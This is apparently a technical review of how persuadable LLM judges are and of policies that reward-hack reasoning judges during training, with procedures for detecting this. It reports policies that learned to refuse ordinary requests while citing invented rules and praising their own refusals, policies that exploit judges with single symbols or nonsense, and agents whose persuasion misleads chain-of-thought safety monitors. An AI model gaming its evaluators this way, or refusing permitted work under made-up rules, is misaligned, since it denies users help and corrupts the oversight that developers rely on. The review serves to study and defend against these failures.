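Two rates describe how a judge responds to being challenged. Let h be the share of right verdicts it gives up and g the share of wrong verdicts it corrects. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures them separately in this way. If the judge starts with accuracy a and someone challenges every verdict, its accuracy changes by

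(1 − a)g − ah

A judge that starts at 80% accuracy has four right verdicts for every wrong one. Challenging its verdicts therefore improves accuracy only if the judge corrects wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, and models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead.

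### Whether thinking makes a model harder to persuade

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models try to talk one another out of correct answers. One model argued for a wrong option in a multiple-choice exam question, and another, which had already answered correctly on its own, read the argument and answered again. Three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) could run with thinking on or off. Turning it on reduced how often they adopted the wrong option by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reduction was 10.4 points when persuaders that reasoned sent their reasoning with the argument.

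On matters of opinion, models were easier to persuade and thinking helped less consistently. In one test, Hunyuan rated its support for a claim from 1 to 5 before and after reading an argument. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the argument, Hunyuan moved 53% of the way to the persuader's position with thinking on and 87% with it off. Against the other three persuaders, the difference was 4 percentage points or less. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning protects a judge mainly where it can check the answer.

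The exam questions measured only h. Nobody gave a good argument to a model that had started with a wrong answer, so we can't tell from the results whether thinking made the models better at weighing arguments or only more attached to their first answer. The researchers also tried a prompt telling the model to look for errors in what it read. This reduced persuasion, but they acknowledge that it can also suppress useful corrections.

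Some of an argument's effect came from its length. Hunyuan's arguments persuaded Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason before answering, 46.3% of the time without Hunyuan's reasoning attached and 65.8% with it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length worked almost as well, at 62.3%. Persuasive wording can also raise a grade even when the answer can be checked. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judges were susceptible to it, often giving inflated scores to wrong mathematics solutions.

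### When the judge hears both sides

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the real judges. Four advocate models wrote short arguments for each side. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases, each time reading the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates.

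The advocates argued each side at random, so if the quality of the arguments made no difference, each would win about half the time. The researchers therefore defined a judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. The measure is 0 if they win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 if one always wins.

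Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The table shows the closed models, each at a lower and a higher reasoning setting. In one condition the advocates knew only the facts and the legal question, and in the other they also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case.

| Judge | Facts only, less → more reasoning | With the real arguments, less → more reasoning |
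|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.128 → 0.103 | 0.117 → 0.107 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.122 → 0.108 | 0.113 → 0.095 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.108 → 0.110 | 0.123 → 0.102 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.125 → 0.170 | 0.153 → 0.157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.145 → 0.201 | 0.134 → 0.186 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.089 → 0.135 | 0.080 → 0.135 |

With more reasoning, the larger models (the top three rows) were less persuadable in five of six comparisons, and the smaller ones were more persuadable in all six. The only statistically significant difference among these was for GPT-5 nano when the advocates had seen the real arguments. Open-weight models showed no consistent pattern.

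A low persuadability score can mean that a judge forms its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score in the study, but swapping the order of the parties changed its decision in 58% of trials, about what a coin toss would produce. With more reasoning, that fell to 31%. Reasoning may have made this judge more persuadable by enabling it to compare the arguments, which would be an improvement.

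Another experiment by Suttle and Lillis supports this reading. Each judge decided a case without any arguments, then saw a single argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its decision 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 at its higher setting.

That trial also showed that how an objection reaches the judge can matter more than its content. At its higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when it read the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 showed no such effect (17% in a fresh prompt, 11% as a reply). Operators who let people contest verdicts should test both arrangements, since a fresh session may be much safer for some judges.

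It is unclear whether the judges were favouring better arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judges consistently found it the least persuasive advocate.

### Judges that are steady until challenged

A judge that gives consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated may still change them when challenged. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the answer the judge had rejected changed 49% of verdicts, and the figure reached 74% when they said that experts disagreed with the judge.

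Human preferences were available for most of the pairs, and 64% of the reversals on those pairs made the verdict worse. This share is high largely because 68% of the judges' initial verdicts were right, which left about twice as many right verdicts to reverse as wrong ones. The judges reversed 45% of the right verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones. Per 100 verdicts, that is about 31 harmful reversals and 17 helpful ones, a net loss of roughly 13 points of accuracy. If the judges had reversed verdicts without regard to merit, 68% of the reversals would have been harmful, so they did only a little better than that.

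Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which they chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts but did not move overall towards the answer the challenge favoured. These figures imply that the judges reversed about as often when the challenge supported their verdict (around 21%) as when it opposed it (around 18%). Being challenged seems to have made the judges change their verdicts, whatever the argument said. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 49% reversal rate when every challenge opposed the verdict, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

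The judges' stated confidence was between 70 and 100 for every verdict, so it was not useful as a warning. Both judges are old models that don't reason before answering, and newer models may behave differently.

### Sustained pressure

*Jagged Judges* tested nine newer models on 14 tasks, including judging whether text was unsafe, toxic or written by AI. Most items were deliberately borderline. After the judge's first verdict, the researchers applied one of six kinds of pressure for up to ten turns. Four were scripted: an expression of doubt, a counterargument, an expert's supposed opinion and a supposed consensus of three reviewers. The fifth cycled through those four, and in the sixth a separate model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

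| Judge | Reasoning | Verdicts changed on identical repetition | Verdicts changed under pressure (average of six kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 3.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 2.1% | 49% |
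| GPT-5 | Off | 4.6% | 58% |

The three judges that reasoned changed their verdicts least under pressure. Most of the comparisons are between different developers' models, but the two versions of Grok-4.1 come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, and the reasoning version changed about half as many verdicts as the other. The reasoning version was also the least consistent judge on plain repetition, so some of its changes under pressure were probably chance. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent on repetition, so an operator who chose a judge by consistency rate alone would have picked it, but it changed almost half its verdicts under pressure.

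Holding a verdict is only useful if the verdict is right. Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of reversals moved away from the correct label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. These shares depend partly on starting accuracy. If the judges began more than 63% accurate, they changed wrong verdicts at a higher rate than right ones under scripted pressure, though they still lost accuracy overall. The shares also pool all nine judges, so they don't show whether the reasoning judges were as reluctant to correct wrong verdicts as to abandon right ones.

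Repeating a mild challenge changed few additional verdicts after the second turn, but a persuader that could adapt kept making gains and had changed about half the verdicts by the tenth.

The judge changed its yes-or-no verdicts sooner than its five-point scores. In the first turn, the adaptive persuader changed 30.5% of verdicts but only 10.2% of scores, counting a score as changed if it moved by at least two points. By the tenth turn, it had changed 54.5% of verdicts and 44.5% of scores. A test with a single challenge would therefore make a judge that gives scores look much safer than it is.

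Testing on borderline items inflates some of these figures. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline sample. The adaptive persuader did equally well on both samples.

Disagreement between judges helps predict which verdicts will change under pressure. The more evenly the nine judges split at the outset, the more often pressure changed the verdict, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. A judge's inconsistency across repeated runs was a weaker predictor (0.42). Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern, with a reversal rate of 43% where the two judges had initially agreed and 75% where they had not, though only 17 pairs fell into the second group. An operator with several judges could send the items they disagree on to a person.

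Safety monitors have a similar weakness. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* found that when an agent argued for forbidden actions, monitors' approvals of those actions rose by 9.5% on average if the monitors could also read the agent's reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that self-justifying reasoning increasingly misled a small monitor but hardly ever misled a larger one.

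### Counting harmful and helpful reversals

An operator can measure both rates as follows.

1. Collect items with known answers and record the judge's first verdict on each. Include enough hard items to produce at least 50 wrong verdicts.
2. Repeat every prompt unchanged and count the changes.
3. Ask the judge to reconsider, without hinting that it is wrong, and count again.
4. Have the same model write an argument for each possible answer, at equal length. Present the two arguments in separate sessions, so that one opposes the judge's verdict and the other supports it.
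5. Count right verdicts given up and wrong verdicts corrected separately, and compare each count with the changes of the same kind in steps 2 and 3.
6. If people will be able to answer back in deployment, continue for several turns. Also compare a reply in the same conversation with an objection put to a fresh session.

Arguments that support the verdict are a useful control. If they cause as many reversals as arguments against it, the judge is reacting to the challenge and not to its content.

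The figures below are invented. Each judge starts with 150 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed on repetition | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Verdicts changed by a neutral request | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Verdicts changed by a supporting argument | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Right verdicts given up after an opposing argument | 45 (30%) | 15 (10%) | 3 (2%) |
| Wrong verdicts corrected after an opposing argument | 25 (50%) | 35 (70%) | 1 (2%) |
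| Accuracy, before → after opposing arguments | 75% → 65% | 75% → 85% | 75% → 74% |

Judge C changes the fewest verdicts. It changes no more in response to arguments than it does on plain repetition, so arguments have no visible effect on it. Judge B changes 50 verdicts and ends up the most accurate. Judge A corrects half its mistakes, but it changes more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Judge C would rank first if the judges were compared only by their total number of reversals.

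In practice, people mostly challenge verdicts that go against them. Suppose a judge rejects 100 answers, 80 of them rightly, and every writer appeals. At the rates in the table, Judge A would then accept 24 of the bad answers and 10 of the good ones, while Judge B would accept 8 bad answers and 14 good ones. The operator should calculate both rates for rejections alone, because a judge may reverse its rejections and its acceptances at different rates.

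Wrong verdicts are usually scarce, so the correction rate g is the harder rate to measure. With 50 wrong verdicts, a correction rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 points.

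## Training a model against a reasoning judge

Training a policy against a judge tests the judge harder than any persuader does. The policy can't reply to a verdict, but it can submit hundreds of thousands of answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well. In Wang's experiments, policies learned to fool judges that gave one-word verdicts, which left open whether a reasoning judge would be harder to fool.

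Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges on tasks such as essays and advice, where no program can check the answer. A much larger evaluator also gave high scores to the policies trained against reasoning judges. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy had learned to fool the evaluator as well as the judge.

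### How the experiment worked

Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a strong model in place of human judgement. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

1. With its reasoning effort set to high, gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then had further training by reinforcement learning.
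3. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.
4. During training, both the policy's own judge and gpt-oss-120b scored its answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The judges needed a lot of compute because they reasoned. Hosting one took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy did, and a full run lasted about five days.

### Judges that don't reason

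Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most policies eventually got the maximum score from the judge they were trained against, while gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help either.

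This is ordinary reward hacking. A developer with a better evaluator can detect it when that evaluator's scores diverge from the judge's, and can then go back to a version of the policy from before that happened.

### Judges that reason

Both scores rose with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The gold-standard score climbed slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The training would have looked successful to anyone who saw only these two scores.

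The researchers then read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it, and praised its own refusal.

In a published example, gpt-oss-120b treats the invented rule as real in its reasoning, concludes that the refusal is correct, and gives the top score. It also considers whether the answer is adversarial and decides that it isn't. Reasoning didn't protect the judge because it started from a false premise that the answer supplied. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers written to win a high score. The researchers revised the prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

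The slow climb before the jump may have been real improvement. If so, stopping training early would have preserved it, but someone watching the gold-standard score would have had no reason to stop.

### The same strategy on a public benchmark

Liu and colleagues also tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The table shows scores after the benchmark's correction for style. "Hard prompts" are mostly difficult software and mathematics questions.

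| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge that compares two answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge that scores one answer | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model scored almost as high as o3 on creative writing and far higher than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The policy trained against the judge that compared responses also nearly matched o3 on hard prompts. It had learned a related strategy suited to comparisons, and its training matched the benchmark's format more closely.

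These results show that a weak policy can find a weakness in much stronger judges that it never trained against. However, the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer, so the strategy may not fool a judge from another company.

### Why the warning sign disappeared

A developer who compares the training judge with an evaluator can detect only the mistakes that the evaluator doesn't share. The evaluator's score falls if the policy moves towards bad answers that only the training judge accepts, but both scores rise if the evaluator accepts those answers too.

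Further experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest what made the difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | Agreement | Did the gold-standard score keep rising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | No | 0.878 | No |
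| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | No | 0.897 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | No | 0.851 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | No | 0.860 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Yes | 0.859 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Yes | 0.893 | Yes |

Judges that had learned to reason without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning still led to visible reward hacking. Differences in agreement don't explain which kind of hacking occurred. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ in agreement by less than 0.01, yet one led to visible reward hacking and the other to hidden reward hacking. The non-reasoning judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, and policies still exploited it visibly.

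Imitation is therefore part of the cause. The judges may have copied weaknesses in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, or imitation may have removed their other weaknesses, so that the policy could exploit only those they shared with gpt-oss-120b. The strategy also worked against GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had imitated, and this fits the second explanation somewhat better. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

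The length of the reasoning mattered as well. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at different effort levels.

| Effort | Average reasoning length | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 0.799 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 0.860 |
| High | 982 tokens | 0.893 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner, and their gold-standard scores fell more. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge did better, but on average not as well as those trained against the high-effort judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies. That holds if "stronger" means a higher score from gpt-oss-120b. But the highest-scoring policy they examined refused to do its task, so the result may also mean that longer reasoning makes a judge's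 remaining weaknesses harder to see.

### A study with the opposite result

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that training against judges that answered immediately usually produced better policies than training against judges that reasoned first. The experiments used Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion on a creative writing task. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge chose one, and training made stories like the chosen one more likely.

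The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. At every size, the thinking judges matched the gold evaluator's choices on such pairs more often than the answer-only judges did. But when the judges were used to train policies, the answer-only judge did better in seven of eight comparisons.

| Policy size | Judge size | Advantage of the answer-only judge (Elo points) | 95% interval |
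|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The figures compare each policy's best rating during training. The average advantage of 126 points means the gold evaluator would pick the response from the policy trained against the answer-only judge about 67% of the time. Each result comes from one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

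A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge showed clear reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions are comparable. Larger policies also peaked sooner against this judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses faster.

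The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, the policies that scored highest had trained against the judges that most resembled the evaluator. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the evaluator reasoned, and the judges that did best had learned from its reasoning. In the creative-writing experiment, the evaluator and the best judges answered at once. The thinking judges in that experiment learned from verdicts alone, much like the reasoning judges that failed visibly for Liu and colleagues.

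Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their answer-only judges and answer-only evaluator may share preferences that have nothing to do with good writing. They had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

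Larger judges generally helped in this study, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The exception was among thinking judges training a 4-billion-parameter policy. The 8-billion-parameter judge reached a peak of 1,507 and the 14-billion-parameter judge 1,451, but a 56-point gap between two single runs could easily be chance. Among answer-only judges, the larger one was clearly better (1,719 to 1,549).

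More training didn't always make a better judge either. One thinking judge agreed with the evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained against the 250-step version was better. A developer who picks the judge with the highest accuracy on clean data may therefore not get the best policy.

### When a more accurate judge is easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch in mathematics, where the judge had a reference answer. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning judge to recognise correct answers written in unusual forms. Among answers that a simpler rule-based checker had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

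After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward from this judge rose sharply, while its reward from GPT-4o, used as an outside check, fell steeply. The policy had begun to submit single symbols or long strings of nonsense. The less accurate judge that the researchers had started from did not fail this way.

GPT-4o worked as a check here because it didn't share the weakness. The researchers had also compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 1,000 answers and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

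A judge that gave its verdict without reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers can steer a judge's intermediate reasoning, and that a direct verdict removes this opportunity. That is plausible, but this judge was also twice the size and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

They were also puzzled that no policy exploited the judge they had started from, even though it accepted single symbols on about 24% of problems in a direct test. They suspected that their policies were too weak to discover this flaw.

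### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a more exact explanation. A policy can learn to exploit a weakness only if it sometimes produces the right kind of bad answer and the judge accepts it. The paper combines the two rates in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × F

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern, and F is the judge's false acceptance rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of bad answers that follow the pattern and are rewarded by the judge in each step.

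One run had 256 responses per step and two patterns that the judge often accepted.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | False acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
| An opening phrase with no solution | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The policy exploited the single symbol first, at step 40, even though the opening phrase would have looked more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

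The study tested a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with seven judges and 14 patterns. On its own, the policy produced the patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so the researchers added them to its earlier training at different rates. The policy learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. It first exploited the pattern with the highest false acceptance rate in only six, and the pattern it produced most often in only two.

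The judges' clean accuracy did not predict which patterns a policy would exploit. Its AUC was 0.379, worse than guessing, though that figure comes from only four judges. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974, and the false acceptance rate alone had one of 0.937. The false acceptance rate therefore predicts fairly well which patterns are at risk, but not which ones the policy will exploit first.

The study also repeated the comparison that had puzzled Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single symbol on 63% of problems, while the original judge did so on 13%. With the same starting policies and hard problems, the fine-tuned judge failed in all three runs and the original failed in one, as expected from these rates.

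Exploitation happened only on hard problems. As in Wang's experiments, training reinforces the responses that score above the average of their group of eight. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted response pushes the policy with a strength of

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems (A ≈ 1.9) and about 64% on easy ones (A ≈ 0.7). When few honest attempts succeed, an accepted bad answer scores further above the average, so the policy learns more from it. A developer who moves a policy to harder problems should therefore expect more reward hacking with the same judge.

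Exposure predicts only the first weakness that the policy exploits. In the run shown in the table, the policy began to exploit the opening phrase at step 50, and by step 300 that phrase had replaced the single symbol. Once one exploit dominates, the policy gains only by switching to a pattern that the judge accepts more often. In all four runs where the researchers blocked a pattern by rule, the policy found another one to exploit.

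The audit also needs a list of patterns to look for, and the 14 on this list don't include the invented rules and self-praising refusals that Liu and colleagues found. A starting policy would rarely produce those behaviors. They emerged after 700 steps or more, whereas these runs stopped at 300. An audit before training can rule out a judge with an obvious problem, but it can't replace checks during training.

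### What the training record can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect wrong answers that the judge accepted. Suppose a judge gives the same verdicts in two situations. In one, every answer it accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. Training depends only on the verdicts, so the rewards, responses and gradients have the same distribution in both situations. An alarm based on them will therefore go off equally often whether or not the judge is accepting wrong answers.

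The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about which answers are right, but a person who reads the responses has some. The argument also applies to adding a second judge that accepts the same wrong answers as the first, because its scores don't help identify those answers.

Some signals from inside the training run can still be useful in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions against judges that checked a list of criteria. They measured how much seeing the criteria raised the probability the policy assigned to its own answers. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With a weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where an outside panel's scores peaked. The training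 judge's scores kept rising until the end or close to it. The signal worked in all four main runs, but the proof means it can't be relied on in every case.

### Choosing an unrelated evaluator

A judge from another company may still share the model's errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors lead a judge to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepts their wrong answers whenever it makes the same mistake.

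Adding judges helps less than it appears to. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. With independent errors, that would have happened on less than one item in the whole set. Averaging removes errors that judges make separately, but as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, it can't by itself remove those they all share.

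A panel of judges can still detect many of the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation but not for rewards. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge was rejected by all three models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the training judges.

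The evaluator's task matters as much as the choice of model. When the panel of three models compared answers using the same list of criteria, it rated the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b above the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When it compared overall quality without the list, it rated the original higher on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. The criteria mostly rewarded including more content, so the policy did that, and a stronger judge could only apply those criteria more faithfully.

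An unrelated evaluator should therefore differ from the training judge in as many ways as possible, including developer, prompt and criteria. The most useful difference is for the evaluator to have information that the judge lacks, such as known answers or test results. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, tracked reward hacking by measuring how far the judge's accuracy fell during training, using correct answers that the reward never used. A model trained to imitate the evaluator should never supply the reward, because the evaluator would then be checking a near-copy of itself.

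### Reading the outputs

Reading the Llama policy's answers revealed what it was doing, which none of the automatic scores had shown. In the creative-writing study, reading also revealed that 94% of the stories from one policy's best-rated point began with the same line, which the ratings had missed. That policy had 4 billion parameters and was paired with an answer-only judge of the same size.

The sample can be small. Reading 60 randomly chosen outputs gives a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 5% of all outputs. The reader should see each full output and the original request, because an answer can look reasonable until someone checks what the user asked for.

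A developer using a reasoning judge for rewards could combine these checks as follows.

1. Before training, sample a few thousand responses from the starting policy and test the judge on any empty, evasive or self-praising ones. Multiply the two rates to get the exposure.
2. Keep some prompts with known answers out of training. At each checkpoint, measure how many wrong answers the judge accepts on them.
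3. Score each checkpoint with an evaluator that has a different developer and different criteria, and that never supplies rewards.
4. Read about 60 outputs at each checkpoint, and add the ten that the judge scored highest.
5. Stop and read more whenever a score jumps, even if every evaluator agrees that the policy has improved. A small model that suddenly matches a frontier model is more likely to have found a weakness than to have caught up.
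6. Save checkpoints often, so that training can resume from before the problem began.

These checks have to continue for the whole run. A trial of a few hundred steps would have exposed most of the weak judges in these studies, but would have ended before the gold-standard score jumped in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

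## Making the judge answer for itself first, and other repairs

Checks during training can reveal that a policy is exploiting its judge, but they don't make the judge harder to exploit. Several studies try to repair the judge itself. The repair with the largest measured effect is commit-first judging, in which the judge settles on its own answer before it uses the one it is grading. This works very well when the judge can solve the task, but it can do harm when the judge can't.

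### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and then judge them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Thinking was switched off when the model wrote its answers, which kept accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers that it could accept. Zhou measured true accuracy separately, by checking the model's answers against the known ones.

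On 1,319 new questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were more convincing. On a subset of 128 questions, the original judge accepted 65% of the old mistakes and 89% of the new ones. The accepted mistakes were also shorter on average, so verbosity bias doesn't explain the change. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdict, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

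The mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. The table shows one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Share of right answers accepted minus share of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
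| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |

The larger Qwen judges did somewhat better, but even the largest ended up accepting three quarters of the wrong answers. This kind of training doesn't always inflate the pass rate. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the rate rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

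### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false acceptance rate and M its false rejection rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a right answer with probability 1 − M and a wrong one with probability F, so its pass rate is

p = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overrates the policy:

p − a = (1 − a)F − aM

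Before training, a was 0.209, F was 0.651 and M was 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, a was about 0.202, F was 0.906 and M was 0.035, which raised the gap to about 0.72. Zhou's headline gap of 0.735 is slightly larger because it averages three runs, while the values of F and M come from the mildest of the three.

F can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. If a policy is right 80% of the time, a judge can overrate it by at most 20 points. When Zhou let the policies reason, their accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. This fits the earlier finding that policies learned to exploit judges on hard problems but not on easy ones. Multiplying F by 1 − a before training gives a rough ranking of which set-ups are most at risk.

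### Why a panel shares the weakness

As a possible remedy, Zhou tested a panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all did. After training, the panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown above, and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges had erred independently, the 55% would have been 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by only about two percentage points.

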